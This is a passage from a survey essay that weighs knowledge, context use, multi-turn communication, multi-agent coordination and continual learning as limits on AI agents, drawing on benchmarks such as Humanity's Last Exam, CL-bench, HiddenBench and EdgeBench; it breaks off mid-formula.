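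Success on multiple-choice questions has another possible explanation, though. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned. Its success would then show that it can use a one-way link when given the candidates. Thinking, which cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine points to two, might help in the same way, by letting the model generate candidate bands and test each one.

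### What scale and thinking improve

Larger models mainly store more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures without thinking rose to as much as 40%. Recall failures rose partly because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, and the smallest Gemma had stored at most 15% of them. Even so, Calderon and colleagues have good reason to doubt that size alone will fix recall failures in models that have already encoded almost everything on the test.

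Thinking helped most with the facts that models recalled worst. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. If thinking only produced better guesses, the difference would probably be smaller. The models also answered more consistently with thinking, so the gains didn't come only from trying a wider variety of answers.

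Frontier models could access 10–20% of the facts only through thinking. Thinking takes extra computation, so a model that uses it only when needed has to detect when its first answer is unreliable. Calderon and colleagues call this a problem of metacognition, so some recall failures are also failures of control. An agent with a search engine faces the same problem when it decides what to look up.

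### Humanity's Last Exam with and without search

If missing facts were the main obstacle, giving a model web access should remove most of its errors. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, is a rough test of this. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present it, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, as a replacement for older exams on which models score above 90%.

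Some questions on Humanity's Last Exam ask for an obscure fact. One that Riemer and Peter (2026) quote in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* asks how many paired tendons a certain bone supports in a hummingbird. Other questions depend mainly on reasoning. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* describes a physics problem about the forces on a block that slides along a rail while attached to a rod. A model with a good grasp of mechanics would need few other facts to solve it.

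In early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's search agent, deep research, had answered 26.6% of an earlier version correctly, against roughly 9% for the best models before it, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Deep research also ran on a newer model, o3, so search was not the only difference. Scores from February and April 2026 allow a comparison within the same model:

| Model | Apparently without tools (There's An AI For That) | With tools (AI Stats) | Difference |
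|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 54.7% | 7.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points |

The lower scores come from There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which records no tools for these runs, and the higher ones come from AI Stats. Both sites collect published results, many from the models' developers. On these figures, tools removed a net 13–18% of each model's errors. Some of this gain may not come from supplying missing facts, because tools can run programs as well as search.

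The exam also understates how much search can help with expert questions in general. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a revision its makers carried out in April 2025. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it, checked each by hand, and deleted those whose answers were easy to find on the web. This removed many of the clearest cases where a model failed because it lacked a fact.

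Scores with tools have nevertheless kept rising. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists a best score of 70.0% in October 2026 and ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first, based on results reported by its developer, Moonshot. Deep research could already search the web in 2025, so web access can't explain the improvement since then. The exam's revision can't explain it either, because Scale AI found that models scored about the same on both versions. Newer models must have become better at finding and using sources, at reasoning, or at recalling stored knowledge.

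Searching well doesn't seem to be enough. Tencent's Hy3, released in July 2026, scored 84.2% on BrowseComp, a test of web search, level with GPT-5.5 and ahead of the other models in the company's comparison. According to iFeng's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), it scored only 53.2% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools. Once a model can search, the exam measures whether it can identify the information it needs, judge specialist sources correctly and reason from them, so its score is a poor estimate of how many facts it lacks.

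### Knowledge that belongs to one job

An accountant new to a firm may know tax law perfectly and still not know that one client always sends its invoices late, or which of two spreadsheets the partners trust. Much of this never gets written down, so it can't be in the training data and a search engine won't find it. People who hold this version of the view can therefore accept that models know nearly all of Wikipedia and do well on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and still think that knowledge is the limit.

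Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, comes close to this view. At a company conference in June 2026, he called context "the most critical factor" for businesses and individuals because models are getting better at turning complex input into output, according to the machine translation in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). Tencent has many products that hold such context, so the view also suits its business.

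A few months earlier, Yao and others at Tencent and Fudan University had published *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CL-bench* tests what models do with new knowledge supplied alongside a task. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the legal system of an invented country, the manual of a new product or a set of experimental data. They made up some of the content, altered real content or used material too obscure or recent for models to have learned much of it. Each context contains everything needed for its tasks, and there are 1,899 tasks in total. GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of them without the context, so stored knowledge contributes almost nothing.

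A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and the model has to meet all of them. In one example, an operator asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods by drone and demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such command. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the mandatory airspace request, even though its explanation mentioned a related error code. It also never filled in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria and failed the task.

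The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 came first with 23.7%, but its successor, GPT-5.2, solved only 18.1%. By May 2026 the best score had risen to 27.9%, for GPT-5.4, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 models at 20.8%.

All-or-nothing marking makes the models look worse than a count of individual mistakes would, but it can't explain some of the differences in scores between types of task. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying legal rules laid out like a reference manual. They did much worse at giving legal advice on a complicated case, with Qwen 3 Max scoring more than 25 points lower. The context supplied the law for both types of task, so the difficulty was probably in deciding how it applied. Scores were lowest, at 11.8% on average, where the models had to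 infer a general law from data or reason within a simulated environment.

CL-bench can't measure unwritten knowledge, because its experts wrote everything down. Each context took them about 20 hours, including the tasks and criteria. An employer who wants to give an agent local knowledge has to do similar work, unless the agent can ask for what its instructions leave out or remember what it learns on the job.

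### Whether an unused rule is missing knowledge

A model can have a rule in its context and still ignore it. Dou and colleagues found that 55–66% of failed answers ignored part of the context and 60–66% misused part of it; many did both. Stronger models ignored parts of the context less often but misused them about as often as weaker models.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, examined these failures in GPT-5.1. They tried twelve existing methods that retrieve relevant passages, reorganise the context or have the model check its work. None scored more than one point higher than giving the model the whole context. They then sorted the criteria into those about the content of an answer and those about local rules for a valid answer, which they call specifications. For example, if a manual says that a skipped event number requires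 a particular warning label, spotting the missing number is content and printing the label is a specification. Specifications made up 55.4% of the criteria and content 22.6%, and the rest were ambiguous.

When asked to list these rules, the model covered 94.4% of the specifications in the marking criteria, which it had not seen. The researchers then had the model list the rules, answer with the list in view, check the answer against the list and repair any violations. With this procedure, GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.55% to 28.14%, about what the newer GPT-5.4 achieved without it, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16.14% to 22.31%.

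This is a cleaner intervention than giving an agent its next sub-goal, because the model writes the list from a text it already has and receives no new facts. A general critique that used the same amount of computation brought no gain, and lists taken from other tasks lowered the score below its starting point. The improvement must therefore come from better use of knowledge the model already had, which is evidence of a failure of control.

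It explains only a small part of the failures, however. Even with the procedure, GPT-5.1 failed almost 72% of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe most failures as near-misses, but only 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, failed on a single criterion. Judging from their averages, a failed answer met only about 64% of its criteria. Specifications cause many failures largely because there are so many of them. They were not unusually hard, since GPT-5.1 met about 77% of them before the intervention, compared with 76% of all criteria.

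If a model doesn't use a rule but, when asked, can state it and say that it applies, the model has the knowledge and fails to act on it. A model that has to discover a law from measurements and gets it wrong never acquired the knowledge, and listing rules won't help. CL-bench contains both kinds of failure, so its total score can't show which ability is the bottleneck.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

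Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, thinks models may store too much knowledge. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he proposed removing some of it and keeping a "cognitive core", according to Global Advisors' *Quote*. The core would keep methods for solving problems and look up facts as needed. He has imagined it as a model with only a few billion parameters.

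His example was nanochat, a program he had written in an unusual style. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, he said models kept misunderstanding the code because they had too much memory of how people typically write such programs. The car-wash answers fit this account too. But in both cases the model might equally have failed to suppress a habit, which better control would fix without removing any knowledge.

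In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that storing a lot of information takes computing power and that many tasks need only a minimum of information, but he doesn't accept that knowledge gets in the way. He argues that an equally clever version of himself who knew far less would have poorer judgment, and he points to young people as an example. Calderon and colleagues also defend stored knowledge, arguing that models need it to be fluent and fast and to connect ideas from different contexts.

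An experiment comparing two models that reason equally well but differ in how many facts they store would decide the matter, but neither side has one. The Gemma results offer Karpathy some support because they suggest that a good part of a larger model's capacity goes into storing facts. They don't show that the smaller models could reason as well as the larger ones.

It also matters which knowledge one removes. A core could do without the name of Jason's great-grandfather in Greek mythology, the subject of another HLE question, because anyone who needs it will know to look it up. But an agent that lacked common-sense knowledge, such as that a car has to be present at a car wash, wouldn't notice the gap and so wouldn't search for the answer. The core would also have to rely on supplied knowledge for almost everything else, and even the best models of spring 2026 solved fewer than three in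 ten CL-bench tasks that way.

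## The view that communication is the limit

Some people think that communication limits the strongest systems more than knowledge or planning does. For example, an employee who knows how a client likes its invoices still has to tell the agent, and the agent has to understand. Some who hold this view think that people can't convey to an agent what they want, which would call for better instructions or for agents that ask more questions. Others think that agents working together don't tell one another what each needs to know, which would call for different ways of exchanging messages or for training in teamwork. They rarely think the problem is fluency, since even the advice to walk to the car wash was clear and grammatical.

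Poor communication is easy to confuse with poor use of the information received. If an agent has the whole message in its context but acts on only part of it, the problem is integration (combining received information into a decision), and a better channel won't help. An experiment can separate the two by giving the agent all the information directly and measuring how much of the performance loss remains.

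### The specification argument

The essay *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, written after the release of GPT-5, starts from a puzzle. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while companies struggled to get agents to do fairly simple office work. The essay's explanation runs as follows:

1. Behind every task is an intention, with a full set of requirements that a correct result has to meet.
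2. The instructions state only some of these requirements. The essay calls the remaining uncertainty the "specification gap".
3. The model fills the gap from its general knowledge and from any documents it has about the job.
4. A more intelligent model fills the gap somewhat better, but it can't recover a requirement that nobody stated and no document contains.
5. In most office work, better instructions and documents would therefore improve the result more than a better model would.

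An Olympiad problem gives all the information a solver needs, but a request for board meeting slides leaves out the company's finances, the risks that worry the board and what people said at the last meeting. According to the essay, a model ten times as intelligent but with the same information would probably make slightly better slides. The whole argument depends on that guess, which the essay doesn't test.

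Manning's *Introduction to Intent-Driven Development*, a book chapter for programmers, gives the example of an agent told to build a password reset. The agent may build one that changes the password but leaves compromised sessions active, so an intruder stays logged in. The chapter calls this a failure of communication more than of the model. But an experienced security engineer would end those sessions without being told to, because the purpose of a password reset is common knowledge in the field. The case therefore looks more like the car wash example, where the model failed to apply knowledge it very probably had.

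A reader commenting under the essay objects more generally that instructions to people are seldom precise or complete either, yet people infer much of what is missing and revise their work after feedback. By this reasoning, an incomplete instruction shows a limit of communication only if a competent person given the same instruction would also fail. This is still true of a good deal of office work, such as work that depends on knowing which subjects to avoid in front of a particular board. But much of what is missing in these cases is unwritten job knowledge, so they also support the knowledge view.

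Even the best models failed most tasks on CL-bench, although the context contained everything they needed. This is evidence against the argument, which also implies that a complete specification would remove most failures. The argument fits short tasks with a definite answer better, since models usually solve these when given a full description.

### One request in several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a user states such a task bit by bit. They split 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions came from existing tests of six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic word problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. In one word problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out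 how long he will need to have 60. In the split version, a small model plays the user. It first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, at most one per turn.

The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. When the models received an instruction one piece at a time, their scores were on average 39% lower than when they received the original instruction in one message. Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so the researchers checked the effect of rewording by listing all the pieces in a single message. The models then kept 95.1% of their original scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 97.3% of the database queries right from the original instruction, 94.9% from the list and 43.8% when the pieces arrived one at a time.

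According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The headline gives 33% as the maximum loss, but the text compares it with the earlier average of 39%. On the Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

Length does not seem to be the main reason models do worse over several turns, although long texts do make models less accurate, and a conversation is longer than a single message because it includes the model's replies. When Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already much less reliable with two. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, found no meaningful relation between the number of turns and the score, but its conversations were short, and someone had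 checked that the earlier turns contained no mistakes by the assistant. Multiple turns may therefore lower performance mostly when a model has to continue from its own errors.

A clean history doesn't remove the whole loss, however. *TurnWise* (2026) isolates the final turn by having a strong model write all the earlier replies. Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, won 23.9% of comparisons on single questions but only 10.0% in conversations. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers to only single questions, it won 42.8% and 37.4%. Adding conversations to the training data made its performance decline even less over successive turns. Ordinary training can evidently reduce the problem, at least in a small model.

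The wording matters more in systems that search a collection of documents before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) applied the same three conditions to 750 questions that each require several facts. For some systems, much of the loss occurred even when the pieces appeared together in one message.

### Messages that arrive and go unused

By the end of a split conversation, the model has every piece of the request in its context. Laban and colleagues used this to test two remedies on the four tasks with clear right answers:

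| How the request arrives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces as a list, one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One new piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One new piece per message, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One new piece per message, all pieces restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The model receives the same complete list in the second and last rows, but in the last row the list follows a conversation that includes the model's own attempts, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. Since the list is complete, the 14-point drop is a failure of integration.

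Laban and colleagues found that models propose a full answer too early, fill in the missing details with assumptions and keep relying on that answer after the real details arrive. The scores of two models trained to reason, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the others'. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. When an instruction came in pieces, the gap between a good run and a bad one more than doubled, to about 50 points. The score in good runs fell by only 16%, so the pieces were often enough for a correct answer.

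In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from similar results. They found that GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5% on the same four tasks. They argue that the user's fragments are ambiguous, so the model guesses what an average user would mean, and a larger model only gets better at that guess. Because the missing information is not in the conversation, they conclude that neither scale nor training can fix the problem.

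Their remedy is a "mediator", a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%, which is good evidence that forgetting is not the main cause. But the mediator's success is hard to reconcile with the claim that the information was absent, because the mediator had only the conversation and some general rules drawn from five examples per task. One of these rules is to collect the figures that the user gave and ignore the assistant's replies. The assistant failed to disregard its own earlier answers, which is closer to a failure of cognitive control than of communication.

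### Users who change their minds

Real users also correct themselves and move on to new tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations of this kind backwards from ordinary test questions. The last message always leaves the user wanting exactly what the original question asked, so the original answer key still applies. In earlier messages the user may withhold a detail, give one that turns out to be wrong (New York first, then Brooklyn) or ask for a related task (find a restaurant before booking a table). GPT-5.5 scored as follows when each type of change occurred twice:

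| Change during the conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details added | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details corrected | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task replaced | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

The software test had only 50 questions and the database and search tests had 100 each, so differences of a few points on these tests mean little. Some of the zeros on the software test occurred because GPT-5.1 and several other models used up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly looking through files.

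GPT-5.5 lost only three points in maths when details were added during the conversation. GPT-5.2 scored just 69.6% on the same type of problem in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The newer model probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the older GPT-5.1 scored 97.0% in Tack and colleagues' version. Their users revealed details only twice, so the first message may have contained more of the problem. The size of the loss evidently depends a great deal on how the experimenter splits the request, and a single percentage for "conversation" is a poor guide to ordinary use.

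Tack and colleagues also separated understanding the request from acting on it. After each turn of the maths conversations, they asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two added details and 96% after two corrections, but only 82% after two changes of task. They then gave GPT-5.5 a correct statement of the current request at every turn of the database conversations. After changes of task, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for the single message. About two thirds of the loss came from losing track of the request, and the rest remained even when the model was given the correct request. Reminding the model to reread the conversation also helped, which suggests that it could sometimes have worked out the request without new information.

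### Whether models ask

All these conversations end with complete information. When a user never supplies a requirement, the agent can get it only by asking, and the specification argument is stronger in this case. Laban and colleagues gave models deliberately incomplete instructions and sorted every reply into one of seven types, including clarifying questions, refusals and attempts at an answer. The simulated user could supply a missing detail if a model asked about it, but the models still tended to answer too soon. Telling them in advance that the conversation would probably be incomplete improved scores by only about 1%. Training models to reason does not reliably help either, as the AbstentionBench results showed.

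Liu and colleagues defend the guessing as a rational result of training, which rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones. Many users do prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions. Guessing is reasonable when a wrong guess wastes a minute of the user's time, but it is a poor policy for an agent that will work for hours before anyone checks the result. An agent that has learned one habit for both situations will sometimes apply it in the wrong one. To ask useful questions, it has to notice that information is missing and judge whether the answer would change what it does. If it can't, the user has to foresee every gap, and writing specifications becomes the bottleneck largely because the model's metacognition is weak.

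### Agents that hold different facts

Groups of agents similarly struggle to find out what they haven't heard. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests this with HiddenBench, which contains 65 group decisions based on the "hidden profile" design from social psychology. Every member of the group knows some facts that favour a wrong option, and each also holds facts that nobody else has. Only the combined facts point to the right answer.

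In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All of them know that West City has supplies, that East Town has shelter and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and a second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the blocked trails.

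Across 15 models, groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right in 80.7%. Part of this gap comes from how Li, Naito and Shirado chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents scored at least 80% with all the facts and at most 20% with only their own share of the facts before discussion. The study's finding is therefore that discussion did little to improve the groups' choices.

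People have the same trouble, though less of it. On three of the tasks, human participants were right 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the model, although the model made better decisions when it had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod in which human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member had.

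HiddenBench is the best evidence for the communication view because the agents could use the decisive facts once somebody mentioned them, but they failed to share those facts or ask for them. Changing the prompts or allowing more discussion did not remove the problem, larger groups did worse, and neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its group would do. But nobody had told the agents that their information differed, which the designer of a real system could easily do. A simple protocol that structured the exchange also improved results substantially across model families. Communication may still be the bottleneck in today's systems, but since a few rules can ease it, there is little reason to expect groups of agents to always fail in this way.

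### Agents that share the work

Agents that divide up a job have to coordinate their actions as well as their facts. *CooperBench* (2026) has two coding agents each add one feature to the same program, where the two changes may conflict. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of cases, about 50% lower than a single agent that built both features. The single agent had twice as much to do, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the pairs' lower score.

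The comparison does not show whether the agents sent each other too little or ignored what they received. *CooperBench* defines coordination as acting and communicating in accordance with others, which covers both. Researchers could separate the two explanations as Tack and colleagues did, by putting a correct, current account of the partner's changes in each agent's instructions. If the pairs then matched the single agent, the problem was in the messages, and if they still broke each other's code, the problem was in how the agents used the information. Researchers could also read the traces and classify the errors, as in the MAST taxonomy of multi-agent failures. Successful pairs sometimes divided roles or resources or negotiated over a conflict, but agents rarely did any of this overall.

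Whether extra agents help depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that groups improve steadily with size on self-contained problems, reaching 89% with five agents on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. On tasks that require many steps in a changing environment, coordination effort and spreading errors outweigh the benefit. The paper describes a "coordination tax": a single agent has the whole history of the task in its context, but a group has to compress that history into messages and loses some of it. This loss is a limit of communication itself, and more intelligent agents would reduce it only by writing better summaries or needing fewer of them.

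Large groups of agents did coordinate in 2026. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that results kept improving up to 128 agents when the agents published their findings to a shared store. Nobody assigned jobs or waited for a particular agent to finish. When one agent in a group of eight failed at every step, the group scored 19.4%, the same as the seven working agents scored alone. Other ways of organising the agents brought diminishing or negative returns as groups grew, which the paper attributes to agents reading one another's output without limit. The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and 19.4% is not a high score. But if adding agents improves results under one arrangement and worsens them under another with the same model, the second arrangement was limiting the group, and a developer can change it without training a new model.

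## The view that memory and learning from experience are the limit

Some researchers think that the lack of memory and learning from experience limits today's AI systems more than anything else. They argue that an agent that starts every job afresh can't become a competent worker, however much it knew at the start and however well it plans. An agent that remembered its earlier jobs would need fewer instructions, because it would already know how a client likes its invoices and which colleague to ask about them.

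Training changes a model's weights, but developers freeze the weights when they release the model. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article on the news site Transformer, the main difficulty with continuing to train a model is that new training tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers have known about this "catastrophic forgetting" for over 35 years. They can reduce it by mixing old material with the new, but that takes preparation and doesn't happen while an agent works. Freezing the weights also prevents users from teaching the model to be racist, which some would do if they could.

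### Dwarkesh Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of the Stroop study) made the best-known case for this view in a June post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These short, self-contained, text-only tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but the models didn't improve, because he couldn't give them lasting feedback.

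Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. The comparison works best for skills that are hard to put into words, and editing a transcript is less clearly such a skill than playing an instrument. But Patel also had trouble when he wrote an essay with a model. Its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten several paragraphs, but the next session retained none of that progress. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shortens a long session into a summary and continues from that. It often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for the change.

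Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added an argument based on how developers spend money. They pay for special environments that train models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that most of this would be pointless if they expected models to learn such skills at work soon. He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once for everybody, but says most jobs also require skills that only one workplace needs. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel replies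 that no laboratory would build a training programme for every such small task, and that a human assistant wouldn't need one.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who replied under the June post, agreed that learning might be the limit for Patel's podcast tasks but doubted that it was for most useful work. In software engineering, the agents of the time couldn't match a person given only three hours, which Greenblatt blamed on their being bad agents or generally confused. The two positions are compatible if the bottleneck changes with the length of the job, since a newcomer can learn little in three hours but an editor who had learned nothing after six months would soon lose the job.

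Greenblatt also thinks that models differ from people in degree. They are worse at judging whether their own work went well, and they need more examples to improve by the same amount. Since models were improving at both, he expected ordinary training methods to narrow the gap.

### Whether notes and long contexts are enough

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He agrees that language models won't learn the way people do but argues that they don't need to. He thinks AI developers should improve the models they have rather than copy human learning, just as aircraft engineers stopped copying birds. He argues that models already pick up subtle context very fast and that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. His evidence includes his own impression that ChatGPT's memory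 feature had become far better, which is about as informal as the evidence from Patel's hundred hours.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be another problem "that is not as difficult as it seems". According to an argument associated with him, a model that can keep months of work in its context and use all of it doesn't need to change its weights, so no new learning method is needed. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes.

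The required length is plausible. In early 2026, some models accepted inputs of one to two million tokens. If an employee reads and hears 20,000 words in a working day, and a token is three quarters of a word, two million tokens would hold everything the employee reads and hears in 75 working days, or more than three months.

However, a model can have all this in its context and still learn little from it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces ImprintBench, a test based on this distinction. A system that has taken in new information should drop beliefs that the information contradicts, combine it with what it knew before, and use it when its relevance to a question is only implied. It should also recognise what it still doesn't know. A model can pass a simple memory test using search results or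 a long context without having these abilities. The low scores on CL-bench also suggest that a longer context alone won't provide them.

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) also object to treating continual learning as a problem of managing context and preventing forgetting. They define it as becoming more competent as the world changes. By that standard, a perfect memory of past jobs matters only if it helps the agent do later jobs better, which is what one would have to measure.

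### A zero for long-term memory

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure the deficit. By their definition, an AGI is at least as versatile and as proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Drawing on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of human test results, they divide cognition into ten abilities and give each a maximum of ten points:

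| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage means acquiring new information from recent experience and keeping it. The tests include remembering the gist of a story after a delay, applying a user's correction in later sessions without a reminder, and carrying out a procedure when given its name. Retrieval covers how well a model can access what it has already stored, and whether it makes things up.

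Hendrycks and colleagues call storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, because a model without it has to learn the same context again in every interaction. A long context window can hide this problem until the material outgrows the window or the session ends, because a model that rereads a story answers questions about it as well as one that remembered it. Rereading also takes more computation as the history grows, so it is a poor substitute for storage on work that lasts for weeks.

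The table stops at GPT-5, so it can't show whether the models of 2026 have improved. The total also depends on giving all ten abilities equal weight, which Hendrycks and colleagues did to reward breadth. They state that the score doesn't directly predict automation. A zero for storage is strong evidence of a deficit, but it doesn't show how much work the deficit keeps a model from doing.

### How the choice of average decides the result

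Adding up the points assumes a strength can make up for a weakness. If a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its arithmetic mean is 81, which sounds close to human. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, prefers a family of averages that includes both:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

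where s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower the value of p, the more a weak ability pulls down the result. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 58% on the arithmetic mean (he uses a slightly different version of the table), 16% on the geometric mean and 24% on the combined measure. GPT-4 scores 27%, 0% and 7%.

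A model with a score of zero would normally have a geometric mean of zero, because the scores are multiplied together, but Fourati gets 16% by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on that number. With the scores in the table above, converted to percentages, replacing GPT-5's zero with 0.000001 gives a geometric mean of about 10, while 0.0001 gives 15 and 1 gives 39. No test of memory is precise enough to distinguish between these replacements. Fourati also notes that his 24% is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but percentages from unrelated tests can agree by accident.

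Fourati penalises weak abilities because human abilities depend on one another, as when reasoning relies on working memory. But a deaf adult would score close to zero on auditory processing, and a strict geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence near zero too. People compensate for missing abilities with other abilities and with tools, and agents can too. An agent that writes good notes and reads them at the right time can do much of what it would otherwise need memory storage to do. Hendrycks and colleagues disregard such strategies because they want to measure the ability itself, but the strategies matter to an employer who wants the work done. Neither average measures how well these strategies work, so finding out requires observing agents on long jobs.

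### Learning within one long task

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's research group Seed, does this with 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least twelve hours, while experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours per task. The agent can run its own tests any number of times and submit its work to a separate judge that scores it against hidden criteria. The researchers collected about 38,000 hours of agent work, mostly from five models that attempted each task three times.

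Progress within single runs was uneven. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave from the detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. The agent used the judge's scores to find the weakest component and worked only on that, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far follows a smooth curve, which the researchers call log-sigmoid:

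S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

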